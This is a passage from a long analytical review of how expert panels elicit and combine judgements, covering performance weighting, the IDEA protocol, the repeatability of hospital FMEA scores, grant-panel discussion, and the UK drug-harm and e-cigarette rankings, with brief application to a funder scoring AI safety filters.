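Critics such as Bolger and Rowe also doubt that a few seed questions can identify the better experts. Cooke's own calculations give them some support. He compares an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time with an overconfident one whose ranges contain it only 60% of the time. On five seed questions, the overconfident expert has a 24% chance of getting the better calibration score. On ten questions, the chance is still 14%.

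Cooke and colleagues found similar instability in a real panel of 20 experts on ice sheets. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 splits of the seed questions, and seven of those eight received no weight in some splits and all of it in others. The researchers acknowledge that such tests support performance weighting as a general method, but not the particular weights given to any one panel's experts.

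They then tested whether experts differ only by luck. For each panel, they shuffled the answers to each seed question at random among the members, creating imaginary experts with a mixture of everyone's answers, and repeated this 1,000 times. If real experts differ only by luck, a real panel should look much like a shuffled one. Two or three of the 49 real panels should then have had higher average calibration than 95% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did.

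This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at stating their uncertainty, at least within a single session, though the researchers expect that luck alone could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. They also argue that the result refutes the view that equal weights are at least as good, but that doesn't follow. Experts may differ in skill, yet ten questions may measure it so roughly that errors in the weights outweigh any benefit from using them. The tests on held-out questions are better evidence of whether unequal weights help.

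### Averaging best guesses or whole distributions

Many organisers ask each expert for a single best guess and average the guesses. Cooke and colleagues compared this with combining the experts' whole probability distributions and taking the median. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. A few very high answers pulled the average of the experts' medians up to 533, but the median of the combined distribution was close to 200.

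Over 570 questions, the averaged medians typically missed by 1.46 times as much as the median of the equally weighted distribution, and by 1.65 times as much as the median of the performance-weighted distribution. Combining whole distributions with equal weights thus reduced the typical error by about a third, and performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%. A funder with little time could use equal weights and get most of the benefit without writing any seed questions. Taking the median of the experts' medians, which also resists extreme answers, might give some of the benefit with even less work, but the study did not test that.

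*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) reports larger differences for the 49 panels. On average, the mean of the experts' medians missed by 1,472 times the true value, compared with 3.8 times for equally weighted distributions and 2.2 times for performance-weighted ones. A few very large misses dominate the first average, so the ratio of 1.46 better reflects the usual gain.

Averaging the ends of the experts' ranges can also mislead. If one expert's 90% range runs from 0 to 1 and another's runs from 10 to 11, the averaged range runs from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's but lies where neither expected the truth to be. Combining the distributions would keep some probability in each expert's range. Hemming and colleagues averaged the ends of ranges in their IDEA study of the Great Barrier Reef, as a simple way to show each group its results.

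### Whether agreement is a good sign

Cooke (2025) tested whether agreement among experts is a sign that they are right. The database had grown to 107 panels by then, and the test used the 40 that had at least ten experts and at least ten seed questions. Those 40 panels had 698 experts and 586 questions in all.

Agreement was a poor guide to how well a panel performed. Panels whose experts tended to err in the same direction had worse average calibration, but the average of their best guesses had smaller percentage errors. Neither relationship was strong. Cooke also looked at whether experts' 90% ranges contained or missed the true value on the same questions. The experts who agreed most with their colleagues in this sense were usually the better ones in well-calibrated panels and the worse ones in badly calibrated panels. A funder who doesn't know whether the majority is right therefore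 can't tell whether an expert's agreement with it is a good sign.

These measures of agreement differ from the spread that a funder would see. Two experts count as agreeing if both their medians are above the truth, even if one median is twice the other, and nobody can calculate this kind of agreement until the truth is known. The paper therefore does not directly show whether a panel with a narrow spread deserves more trust than one with a wide spread, but it weakens the general claim that experts who think alike are probably right.

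Larger panels did not have smaller percentage errors either. Extreme errors were common enough that adding an expert often added another very inaccurate estimate to the average. Cooke advises looking for better experts rather than more of them.

### The second private estimate

In IDEA, experts give a second private estimate after discussion. In the Great Barrier Reef study, Hemming and colleagues could check only 13 of their 14 questions because the method of reporting stranded turtles changed during the study. The groups' averages almost always beat individual participants, and the second round improved both individual and group judgements.

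The participants' comments show the kinds of error that the second round can remove and that an average of the first estimates would have included. One question asked for the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a particular reef, which was 0.14 per two-minute survey. One participant had entered 60 after confusing the density with the percentage of coral cover, and corrected it to 0.6. Another had placed the reef too close to a different town and, after checking, lowered the estimate to 4, which was still far too high.

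Some of the improvement probably had little to do with discussion. Two questions had ambiguous wording, which the facilitator clarified between rounds. The study also had no comparison group that simply answered twice, and in Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment people improved even without feedback. Still, the study suggests that the combination of feedback, clarification, discussion and a chance to reconsider is worthwhile.

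A larger test came from a forecasting tournament that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to forecast political, economic and military events. One question was whether the Turkish government would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. One team used IDEA on 155 questions, with 150 participants working mostly in groups of about ten.

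The organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). About three-quarters of the Brier scores and about two-thirds of the calibration scores improved from the first round to the second.

Hanea, Burgman and colleagues report in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that the correlation between tournament participants' answers was effectively the same before and after they talked. Perhaps the private second estimate protected their independence, or perhaps they had all been reading the same news already. One of the main arguments against letting experts talk is that discussion makes their errors more alike and so reduces the benefit of averaging. Whatever the explanation, the result weakens that argument, provided that the experts answer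 alone afterwards.

### Teams in the forecasting tournament

The Good Judgment Project, which won the tournament, randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in teams. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that those in teams were more accurate. Team members exchanged information and arguments, but each gave their own probabilities, which the project combined by formula.

The comparison therefore supports sharing information, but it does not show whether teams would have done better or worse if they had to agree on one probability. Team members were also trained to work together and may have tried harder because teammates could see their efforts, so sharing information may not account for the whole gain.

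Most of the forecasters' questions also resolved within a year, so they could learn from their mistakes and organisers could find out who was good. From the third year, the IDEA team put its best forecasters from the previous year into a special group without telling them, and the Good Judgment Project did something similar on a larger scale. The funder's experts would lack this advantage, because untested safety measures have no results to learn from or to use in selecting a panel.

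### Weights without a track record

Most of the evidence for performance weights concerns quantities, such as the number of contaminated samples. If the funder instead asks for the probability of a single event, it needs many more seed questions to measure experts' skill reliably, because each event either happens or doesn't. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues looked for other signs of skill that organisers could use when they have no seed questions.

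Researchers compared 21 ways of combining experts' probabilities. Some gave more weight to experts with narrow ranges, on the theory that they knew more. Others favoured experts who changed their minds after discussion, wrote longer comments, gave more reasons, or used precise figures such as 63% instead of 65%. One used scores from a short quiz on statistics and research methods.

Only one dataset had enough information to test all 21 methods. For that dataset, 25 participants, mostly postgraduates and early-career researchers, used IDEA to judge whether 25 published findings in social and behavioural science had held up when other researchers repeated the studies. The researchers who compared the methods also tested up to 15 of them on the tournament's IDEA data and six on forecasts from the Good Judgment Project.

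The choice of method made little difference. Average Brier scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.15 across the methods on the published findings, from 0.09 to 0.10 on the IDEA forecasts, and from 0.06 to 0.08 on the Good Judgment forecasts. The plain mean and the median usually ranked near the bottom, but by small margins. Four of the five methods with the best Brier scores on the published findings used the width of people's ranges. Counting reasons did not help much. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues say it isn't clear that such weights justify the extra work of collecting the information.

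Extremising, which pushes the average closer to 0% or 100%, did best overall. It suited these datasets because the average was on the right side of 50% for more than 84% of questions. On harder questions, where the average is often on the wrong side, extremising would make the errors worse. The funder can't tell in advance which kind of question it has, so a plain average of private second estimates is probably safer.

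### From seed questions to untried measures

Almost all of the evidence for performance weights comes from using experts' performance on some seed questions to predict their performance on others. The funder needs to know whether performance on seed questions predicts performance on the questions of interest. Cooke notes that researchers later learned the answers to those questions in a few studies, but that in most cases the answers come too late for the decision.

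Williams gives reasons for both optimism and doubt about whether specialists who did well on the seed questions would also judge other subjects well. They may have done well because they are good at judging how much they know, a skill that may carry over. Or they may have happened to know the statistics on motor neurone disease, which may not help them judge a new diagnostic test. A score on ten questions can't distinguish between these explanations.

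Answers to seed questions also can't reveal whether an expert has a stake in the result. A specialist who helped write the grant application has a reason to hope the new test works, but no reason to exaggerate the number of patients in the Netherlands, and so could earn a high weight on the seed questions and still be too optimistic about the test.

Williams could partly check for this by asking the seven specialists from outside the project. Their answers about the trial covered much the same range as the insiders', which is mildly reassuring. But only two of the outsiders answered all the questions about the trial, and all seven rated their knowledge of the new test at 1 or 2 out of 5. The expert who would have received 97% of the weight in a combined panel of ten answered only the seed questions, so under the Classical Model that weight had to go to others.

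The funder would face similar problems with filters on AI models. The people who know most about a new filter may be the ones who built it, and they could answer questions about last year's email filters well and still be too hopeful about their own. Last year's figures also include the effects of whatever attackers did in response to the filters, whereas experts have to predict that response for a filter that no company has installed.

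The funder could write seed questions that are closer to the real task. For example, if a company is about to test a new filter, the experts could forecast how many attacks will get through, and the funder could score the forecasts when the results arrive. Such questions would better measure the relevant skill, but a short test might still end before attackers have time to adapt.

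## Studies in which the same items were scored more than once

For most safety measures, nobody knows the right score, so researchers can't tell which scoring method is most accurate. They can still test whether a method is repeatable, meaning that a second team, or the same team using another procedure, would give the same items similar scores. Repeatable scores can be wrong, because two teams can make the same mistake. But if one team ranks a failure first and another team in the same hospital ranks it near the bottom, the hospital's safety spending depends partly on which team it happened to ask.

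Most of these studies come from hospitals that used FMEA, so the teams scored failures rather than remedies. Scores for remedies also depend on a forecast, so they are probably less repeatable.

### One team, two procedures

Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, compared the scores a group agreed on with the averages of its members' private scores. A team at a British hospital listed 30 things that could go wrong when nurses give chemotherapy, such as leaving out a drug. Ashley, Dexter and colleagues (2011), in *Improving the Safety of Chemotherapy Administration*, give more detail. The team had eight members, but only the nurses who gave chemotherapy did the scoring. Each nurse first wrote down ratings from 1 to 4 for how likely and how severe each failure was. The nurses then discussed the failures and agreed on ratings. Multiplying the two ratings gave a score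 from 1 to 16, and a failure needed at least 8 to qualify for further attention.

The two procedures gave different scores for almost three-fifths of the failures, and the difference was substantial for just over a third. With agreed scores, 17 of the 30 failures reached the cutoff, almost twice as many as with averaged scores (which suggests about nine).

Perhaps the discussion made the nurses aware of dangers some had overlooked. But part of the gap may arise because the cutoff was designed for whole numbers and is too high for averages. At least eight of the 17 agreed scores were exactly 8, which on these scales requires a 4 and a 2. Since 4 is the highest rating, an average can equal 4 only if every nurse gives a 4. Suppose four nurses all rate a failure's likelihood at 2, three rate its severity at 4, and one rates it at 3. The averages multiply to 7.5, and the failure misses the cutoff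 unless someone rounds up. If the nurses discuss it and the fourth agrees to a 4, the score is 8 and the failure qualifies.

Ashley and Armitage still prefer agreement. They argue that it exposes differences in scores and reasoning so the team can resolve them, and that the team learns and communicates better as a result.

The first argument doesn't really favour agreed scores over averaged ones. The nurses could see exactly where they differed because they had written down private ratings, and averaging requires private ratings too. They could have compared those ratings, talked, and then rated privately again, as in the IDEA protocol.

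The second argument has some support. Ashley and colleagues report that teamwork and communication improved, and members gave mostly positive ratings in an anonymous questionnaire. But no other team discussed the failures and then averaged its members' scores, so it is unclear whether agreeing on a number added any benefit beyond the discussion. The exercise also took about 150 person-hours.

The team used the scores only as a first filter and picked 12 failures to work on. It passed over some that had reached the cutoff, either because existing controls seemed good enough or because staff would almost certainly notice the error in time. It also included one with a score of only 4, giving chemotherapy to a patient who was not fit for it. The reasons for these choices came out of the discussion and don't appear in the agreed scores.

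### Two teams, one process

Ashley and Armitage's comparison can't show what a different group of nurses would have agreed on. Shebl (2010) tested this in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* with two teams of seven, recruited from two hospitals in the same London trust. Both teams analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. They had the same hospital guidelines, the same pair of facilitators and the same fixed first and last steps. Each team met four times for 90 minutes and agreed on its scores.

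The teams described the process in much the same way, and each listed 50 failures. Only 17 failures were on both lists, so each team found about a third of what the other had found. The teams didn't give the same risk priority number to any of the 17. Some of the pairs were far apart:

| Failure | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong patient gets the drug | 12 | 168 |
| The patient has no tube in a vein for the drug | 16 | 240 |
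| Nobody writes the prescription | 96 | 80 |
| The nurse gives the drug at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
| The doctor does not check the blood results | 168 | 280 |

Overall, the second team's numbers for the shared failures were almost four times as high as the first's. The teams also ranked the failures differently, which matters more than the difference in level because a hospital would work down the list from the top. For the 17 shared failures, the rank correlation between the teams' numbers is about 0.4, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. No failure appeared in both teams' top five. The first team's top five concerned prescribing and monitoring, while three of the second team's concerned giving the drugs. The teams proposed 26 and 39 remedies, and only nine appeared on both lists.

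The members' jobs may explain some of this. The first team had two consultant microbiologists and a laboratory manager, while four of the second team's seven members were pharmacists. With only two teams, Shebl couldn't separate the effect of professions from that of personalities or chance. The study also can't show whether averaging would have been more repeatable, because both teams scored by agreement. Shebl offered members the chance to score alone between meetings. The first team accepted, but only two of its seven members sent in any scores.

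Two more closely matched teams did no better. In *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021) divided 13 pharmacists at a Sri Lankan teaching hospital into two teams with a similar mix of experience. They used two teams mainly to keep the pharmacy running, not to test repeatability. Both teams studied how the hospital dispenses medicines to outpatients, and each had to agree unanimously on every score.

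Their table gives both teams' scores for 24 failures that both had identified (though the text gives the overlap as 69). The members of each team had all agreed on its scores, but the two teams gave the same score to only four of the 24 failures. One team scored copying the wrong dose onto a label at 36 out of a possible 100, its second-highest score for a shared failure, and the other scored it at 6. The rank correlation across all 24 is about 0.04, so a manager could predict almost nothing about one team's ranking from the other's.

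Disagreement between teams is easier to justify when they work in different places. Ahmed, Bossenberger and colleagues (2021), in *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis*, compared two institutions that gave the same whole-body radiation treatment on the same equipment. Only six failures appeared in both institutions' top 20. The researchers suspect that day-to-day practice differs between the institutions. If so, both lists could be right. That explanation is weaker for teams from the same trust, and weaker still for teams from the same pharmacy.

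Private scoring doesn't guarantee repeatable results either. In *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*, Bright, Foster and colleagues (2022) had two groups from one clinic score the same list. The six people in the first group had taken part in several training sessions and drawn up the list themselves, while the five in the second had a single 30-minute session. Everyone scored alone, and the researchers averaged the scores within each group. They found a statistically significant difference between the groups for only 5% of the 165 risk priority numbers, and concluded that short training gives similar scores.

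This is weak evidence of agreement. At the usual threshold, about 5% of such tests come out significant even if the groups don't differ, and with five or six people in each group the tests would miss most real differences. The groups' overall averages differed clearly, at 68 and 95. The clinic had considered a cutoff of 92, which picked out 33 failures on the first group's scores. The second group's median was 96, so the same cutoff would have picked out at least half of its list.

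Bright and colleagues found larger gaps between professions. Physicists and radiation therapists differed significantly on 44% of the detectability ratings, and the physicists usually thought errors would be harder to catch. The mix of professions in a group therefore affects its average score, and an agreed score may depend on which profession's members argue harder.

The clinic made unusually good use of the disagreement. It had time to work on only a few of the 33 failures, and chose six of them partly because the first group's scores for them varied so much, on the assumption that disagreement was itself a risk. The clinic couldn't have done this if the group had agreed on one number for each failure.

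### What the incident records showed

When two teams disagree, comparing their results can't show which is right. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber therefore checked the two London teams' results against three years of incident reports from the same trust.

They found 22 relevant reports. Thirteen described kinds of failure that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were about doses that patients never received. This was the most commonly reported problem, and neither team had thought of it, so comparing their lists would not have revealed the gap.

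The scores didn't match the reports well either. The teams mostly rated the severity of these failures at 5 to 7 out of 10, but reports of the same kinds of failure recorded little or no harm. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who filed the reports expected them to recur about once a year.

The teams did not necessarily exaggerate. Hospital staff report only a small fraction of errors, and Shebl, Franklin and Barber cite a study in which voluntary reports caught 1% of prescribing errors. At that rate, 22 reports in three years would correspond to about 60 errors a month, and the teams' frequency ratings could be closer to the truth than the records. For severity, staff reported what had happened to a patient, whereas the teams may have imagined the worst that could happen. The missing doses are firmer evidence against the teams, because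 under-reporting can't explain why they overlooked a problem that staff did report.

### Grant panels and the effect of talking

None of these hospital studies had several teams score the same items both before and after discussion, which is needed to find out whether discussion makes scores more repeatable. Studies of grant review have done this. The procedure is similar, in that reviewers score proposals alone, then meet and either settle on a score or vote again. But judging a research proposal involves taste as well as fact, so the results may not fully apply to safety measures.

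Fogelholm and colleagues (2012), in *Panel discussion does not improve reliability of peer review for medical research grant proposals*, had two panels assess the same 65 proposals on a six-point scale. They measured agreement between the panels with kappa, a statistic that is 0 if people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.23 both for the scores the panels reached after discussion and for a plain average of the reviewers' first scores.

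So the meetings didn't make the result depend less on which panel a proposal went to. After discussion, the panels' scores were two or more points apart for 26% of the proposals, compared with 14% for the averages. This comparison favors averaging, because averages tend to fall near the middle of a scale and so have less room to differ. The kappa estimates are also imprecise, so discussion could have had a modest benefit or harm that went undetected.

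Pier and colleagues (2017), in *"Your comments are meaner than your score"*, set up four panels of experienced US National Institutes of Health reviewers and gave them the same pool of applications. After discussion, members of each panel agreed more with one another, but the panels agreed less with each other.

Video recordings of the meetings suggest a reason. Reviewers often discussed what the numbers meant, for example by telling a colleague that a score was too generous for the criticisms that came with it. Through these discussions, each panel developed its own understanding of the scale. Advocates of discussion claim that it gives people shared definitions, but here it apparently did so only within each panel.

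This matters to a funder that divides the scoring between panels. If one panel scores the filters and the outside testing while another scores the security measures and the reporting scheme, part of the difference in scores may come from the panels, and agreement within each panel would hide this. The funder could have one panel score everything, or have both panels score a few of the same measures to see how much their scores differ. It could also define the points on the scale in writing before anyone meets.

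### Starting from a number on the screen

Some teams collect private scores and then revise them together, which seems to show how much difference discussion makes. Swanson, DiCostanzo and colleagues (2024), in *Multi‐phase failure modes and effects analysis for low dose bilateral whole lung irradiation*, did this for a trial of radiotherapy in patients with severe COVID-19. Three physicists first cut a long list of possible failures down to 30. Thirteen staff members then scored these alone. Two months later, some of the thirteen met, looked at the median scores and recommended changes.

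According to the paper's tally, the group lowered the risk priority numbers of 21 failures and raised those of nine, though the paper also describes three numbers as unchanged. The group lowered severity more often than any other rating. Swanson and colleagues count eight failures in both the group's top ten and the private top ten, and conclude that private scoring may be good enough for finding the main risks.

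That count is slightly too high, because the group split one failure, the misuse of protective equipment, into putting it on and taking it off. Seven of the original ten failures stayed in the top ten, but their order changed. The score for failing to disinfect the treatment couch properly fell from 144, the joint highest, to 96. Taking off protective equipment wrongly came top with 140, although the combined failure had scored only 105. A cutoff of 100 would have selected five failures from the private medians and two from the group's scores, with only the misuse of protective equipment on both lists.

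The remaining agreement is hard to interpret because the group started from the medians. Anyone who wanted to change a number had to argue against the displayed figure, and a group in a hurry would probably leave most figures close to where they were. Anchoring could therefore have made the private and group scores more alike than if the group had scored the failures from scratch. But some of the changes may have come from what people learned about COVID-19 in the two months between the rounds, rather than from group discussion.

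The discussion did reveal one clear problem with the private scores: participants had understood some of the items differently. Nobody had noticed because they had no chance to ask questions during the survey.

Discussion may change broad categories less than exact numbers. In an abstract from the *2014 AAPM Spring Clinical Meeting* (2014), a radiotherapy team divided 81 steps into high-, middle- and low-risk groups according to its members' average scores. After reviewing the groups, it recommended moving only ten steps to a different group. However, here too the team started from a proposed answer, and three broad groups leave less to disagree about. Three groups may still be enough if the funder only needs to know which measures deserve a closer look.

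### Discussion without a forced agreement

In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026), nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario independently scored possible failures in radiotherapy, then compared and discussed their results. They paid most attention to items where the standard deviation of any rating was above three points on the ten-point scale. Each physicist could then revise their scores, but the group did not have to reach agreement.

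At first, much of the disagreement came from vague descriptions. The physicists rewrote the items as concrete situations and removed duplicates, and their scores moved closer together. Discussion produced this benefit without the physicists agreeing on any score.

They continued to disagree about detectability. Their centres had different equipment, software and routines, so an error that one centre would probably catch might go unnoticed at another. In that case the nine scores differ partly because each is correct for its own centre, and one agreed score would be wrong for many of them. The funder could have the same problem if its experts have different companies in mind when they score a filter.

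The physicists kept their separate scores, so they could try several ways of combining them for the final list of 63 failures. They also tried two rules for choosing which failures to act on. The traditional rule selected failures with risk priority numbers in the top quarter, plus any with a severity of at least 8. The newer rule, action priority, comes from the car industry and uses a lookup table that gives most weight to severity.

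| How the nine physicists' ratings were combined | Failures selected by the traditional rule | Failures selected by action priority |
|---|---|---|
| Average of each rating | 24 | 8 |
| Highest of each rating | 30 | 38 |
| Lowest occurrence, highest severity, average detectability | 30 | 7 |

Rangel and colleagues favour action priority, partly because it seemed less sensitive to differences between scorers. Their results on this are mixed. Action priority selected almost the same number of failures with the first and third methods, but nearly five times as many when each rating came from the most pessimistic physicist. The number selected by the traditional rule varied less, but mainly because that rule takes about a quarter of the list whatever the scores are.

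No formula determines which row of the table to use. A hospital that most wants to avoid a catastrophe might choose to work on 38 failures, while one with a small staff might have to limit itself to eight. If the physicists had agreed on one score for each failure, they would have made this choice without noticing, and nobody could have redone the calculation with a different choice.

### Differences that nobody wrote down

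Many teams that collect private scores later agree on consensus scores and publish only those. The private scores can differ widely. In a study of lung radiotherapy, *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021) report that members of a British team differed by more than five points, such as a 2 and an 8 on a ten-point scale, on at least one rating for 17 of 34 failures. The team discussed these failures and settled the scores by consensus.

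Bry and colleagues, who studied the camera system for radiotherapy, report that they did not formally record or analyse how their two physicists' scores differed before the team agreed on scores. They give the gaps only for the nine failures that reached the cutoff of 100, not for the other 29. If one physicist's ratings for a failure multiplied to 120 and the other's to 50, the failure would probably have missed the cutoff, and readers would not know that one of the two scorers had rated it above 100. A gap matters most in such cases, because nobody re-examines a failure that missed the cutoff.

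It also isn't clear what "consensus" meant in that study. Bry and colleagues call the final figures consensus scores, but their table labels them as averages, and many end in a half, as the average of two whole numbers often does. The discussion may or may not have changed any of the physicists' ratings before they were averaged.

In *Investigating the Effect of Hospital Infection Control Informatization on Optimizing Microbiological Specimen* (submission, 2026), Wu, Zhan and colleagues describe how nine specialists at a Chinese hospital scored 30 reasons why staff might fail to send a sample to the laboratory before starting antibiotics. The nine scored alone, then met and agreed on final ratings from 1 to 10. Two of the resulting risk priority numbers, 146 and 158, can't be the product of three whole numbers in that range (146 is 2 × 73, and 158 is 2 × 79). Perhaps the specialists agreed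 on fractions, or perhaps someone made a mistake. Readers can't check the arithmetic without the private scores.

The paper's abstract also gives doctors' poor awareness of the testing rules a risk priority number of 56, while its table gives 126. By the convention that Wu and colleagues cite, a hospital must act on any number above 125, so it must act on this problem only if the table's figure is correct. The nine specialists' private ratings would at least show which figure is closer to what they thought before they met.

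## Public bodies and scientific panels that scored options by agreement

The hospital teams mostly scored failures for their own use, so anyone who doubted a number could ask a colleague how the team had reached it. Public bodies publish their scores, and the ministers, journalists and judges who read them didn't hear the discussion. Three British exercises, which scored drugs, nicotine products and ways of dealing with radioactive waste, show what readers miss when they see only the scores. Lawrence Phillips of the London School of Economics (LSE) worked on all three, and each used the decision conference, a kind of meeting he has long promoted.

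### How a decision conference works

In a decision conference, a group builds a multi-criteria model, usually over one to three days. A facilitator runs the discussion without offering opinions on the subject, and software shows the model on a screen as the group builds it.

If the public funder held a scoring session, its experts would score the four measures on one criterion at a time. For reducing harm, they would give 100 to the best measure and 0 to the worst, then debate where the other two belong. They would record each score once nobody objected. The group would then weight the criteria by comparing the difference between the worst and best measure on each one (swing weighting), and software would add up the weighted scores for each measure.

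Sensitivity tests come last. The group changes a disputed score or weight and checks whether the ranking changes. If one expert gives the filters 80 and the rest give them 50, the facilitator can try both scores. If the filters rank first either way, nobody has to change their score. If they don't, the group knows to spend more time on the disagreement. Outside readers get the same benefit only if the report includes the tests as well as the agreed scores.

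Phillips and Bana e Costa (2007), in *Transparent prioritisation, budgeting and resource allocation with multi-criteria decision analysis*, address the practical problem that people who dislike a decision may resist carrying it out. A group that has built the model should understand the decision better and feel more committed to it. Phillips treats the model as an aid to thinking, which is good enough once the group learns nothing new from working on it. LSE reports that the European Medicines Agency used decision conferences to design a scheme for assessing medicines, and found the scheme more transparent and consistent. Phillips also co-wrote the British government's manual on multi-criteria analysis. This is evidence that organisations find decision conferences useful, but it doesn't show that the agreed scores are accurate.

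### Ranking drugs by harm

In 2009 the British government dismissed David Nutt, a psychiatrist, as chair of its advisory council on drugs after he publicly criticised how the law classifies them. He then founded the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs. *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) describes a one-day workshop in which the committee's members, including two invited specialists, scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Nine criteria covered harm to the user, such as death and dependence, and seven covered harm to others, such as crime and damage to families.

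*Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies* explains that the most harmful drug on each criterion scored 100, and a score of 0 meant no harm. The group then weighted the criteria by comparing the drugs that had scored 100. It might ask, for example, whether the worst drug for crime does more damage than the worst drug for dependence. The group had to score 20 drugs on 16 criteria, or 320 scores in all, which left about 90 seconds for each in an eight-hour day, not counting time to discuss the weights.

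ChemistryViews, a chemistry news site, gives the totals and most of the part scores for the top three drugs (alcohol's score for harm to users follows by subtraction):

| Drug | Harm to users | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |

Alcohol's first place is fairly robust. Crack would overtake it only if harm to others, relative to harm to users, had less than about two-fifths of the weight the panel gave it. But on harm to users alone, alcohol ranks behind crack, heroin and methamphetamine.

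Imperial College London's *Alcohol most harmful drug based on multicriteria analysis* (2010) reports a ranking by total harm, which includes harms such as economic cost that depend on how many people use a drug. Far more people drink than take heroin, so the ranking does not show that a drink is more dangerous than a dose of heroin, although a casual reader could take the headline that way.

In *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, Jonathan Caulkins, Peter Reuter and Carolyn Coulson object to any such ranking, arguing that a single measure hides dimensions of harm that can't be compared with one another. Their 2011 debate with Nutt was about an earlier ranking from 2007, but the objection applies equally to the 2010 one, whose weights convert deaths, crimes and broken relationships into the same points.

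Rolles and Measham, also writing in 2011, objected that the scores mix the harm a drug does with the harm done by the laws against it. For example, if heroin users steal to pay black-market prices, the thefts raise heroin's score for crime, even though legal heroin would be cheaper. A parliament that cited this score to justify the ban would be treating an effect of the ban as a reason for it.

Nutt conceded part of the case, replying that the ranking "ain't perfect but is nevertheless good enough to be useful" (Medical Xpress, 2011). He added that any law which sorts drugs into classes already reduces their harms to one scale, so politicians are used to working with such estimates. That is a good answer to critics who accept legal classes but reject scores. A published model also lets critics change the weights, which they can't do with a legal class. But changing the weights doesn't answer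 Rolles and Measham, because no choice of weights can separate the harm of a drug from the harm of a ban if the panel scored them together.

*Psychopharmacology of Methamphetamine in Relation to the United Kingdom Sentencing Guidance* uses the panel's scores to argue about how British courts should treat methamphetamine. It cites the part scores for harm to users, 37 for crack, 34 for heroin and 32 for methamphetamine. The paper warns that the scores "do not function as sentencing tables", but also calls them highly informative. Because the panel agreed on a single figure for each drug, a judge can't tell whether the two-point gap between heroin and methamphetamine reflects a real difference or would have disappeared if the panel had met on another day.

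### When later panels agree

Other panels have since produced similar rankings. In 2015 van Amsterdam, Nutt and colleagues reported that 40 experts from across the European Union had scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Alcohol scored 72, heroin 55 and crack 50, nearly the same as the British figures. In 2019 Bonomo and colleagues reported that an Australian panel had also ranked alcohol first, at 77, followed by crystal methamphetamine at 66 and heroin at 58.

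The panels agreed much more closely than the two hospital teams that scored the same failures, which suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on who is on the panel. But the panels were far from independent. Most later studies reused the 2010 criteria with minor changes, according to *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process*. Nutt co-wrote both the European and the Australian reports, and Phillips co-wrote the European one. Many of the experts had probably also seen the British ranking, which newspapers had covered widely. If the criteria count the effects of prohibition as harms of heroin, every panel that uses them will make the same mistake, and using 40 experts instead of a dozen won't correct it.

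Panels that used other methods are better evidence of whether a ranking depends on the method. *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics* notes that panels in the Netherlands, Scotland and France relied on ad hoc assessments instead of the full multi-criteria procedure. The German experts in that study placed alcohol among the most harmful drugs, along with methamphetamine, heroin and cocaine. So alcohol's high ranking holds under at least some changes of method.

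The ranking holds up less well when different people do the rating. *Differences between users' and addiction medicine experts' harm and benefit assessments* reports how drug users rated 13 substances from 0 to 4. The users put heroin, cocaine and amphetamines at the top, with alcohol below them in the same high-harm group. Users may know more than doctors about some effects, but may also play down the harm their own drug use does to others.

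Nobody can say which group has the right totals, because the totals depend partly on values. But some of the component scores are matters of fact. Researchers could compare a panel's scores for deaths with death records, which would test the panel's accuracy in a way that a comparison with another panel can't.

### From a score of 4 to "95% less harmful"

In 2013 Nutt's committee convened an international panel to do the same for nicotine. The panel scored 12 products on 14 criteria, according to *A Risk Assessment Matrix for Public Health Principles*. Cigarettes scored worst at 100, followed by small cigars at 64. Electronic cigarettes scored 4 in the 2014 paper by Nutt, Phillips and colleagues.

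In 2015 Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, published a review by outside academics. The review drew on the panel's work and other sources, and endorsed the estimate that e-cigarettes are around 95% less harmful than smoking. The figure soon appeared in newspapers and in advice to smokers.

The panel's total of 4 for vaping was a weighted mixture of forecasts and values, because its criteria came from the drug study and included crime and economic cost as well as disease. Most people would probably take "95% less harmful" to mean that vaping causes about a twentieth as much illness and death, which is not what the total measured. The panel gave no range for the 4. Nutt and colleagues had acknowledged that they lacked hard evidence about most of the products on most of the criteria, but the slogan didn't include this caveat.

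Subtracting the score from 100 also makes the uncertainty look smaller. If the panel had settled on 8, the slogan would have been "92% less harmful", which sounds much the same even though the estimated harm from vaping would be twice as large. That harm is what matters for somebody who has never smoked.

An editorial in *The Lancet* attacked the claim, objecting that the estimate came from a small group who had not been chosen for expertise in tobacco control and had almost no evidence about harm. It also noted that the journal that published the scores had warned readers about possible conflicts of interest.

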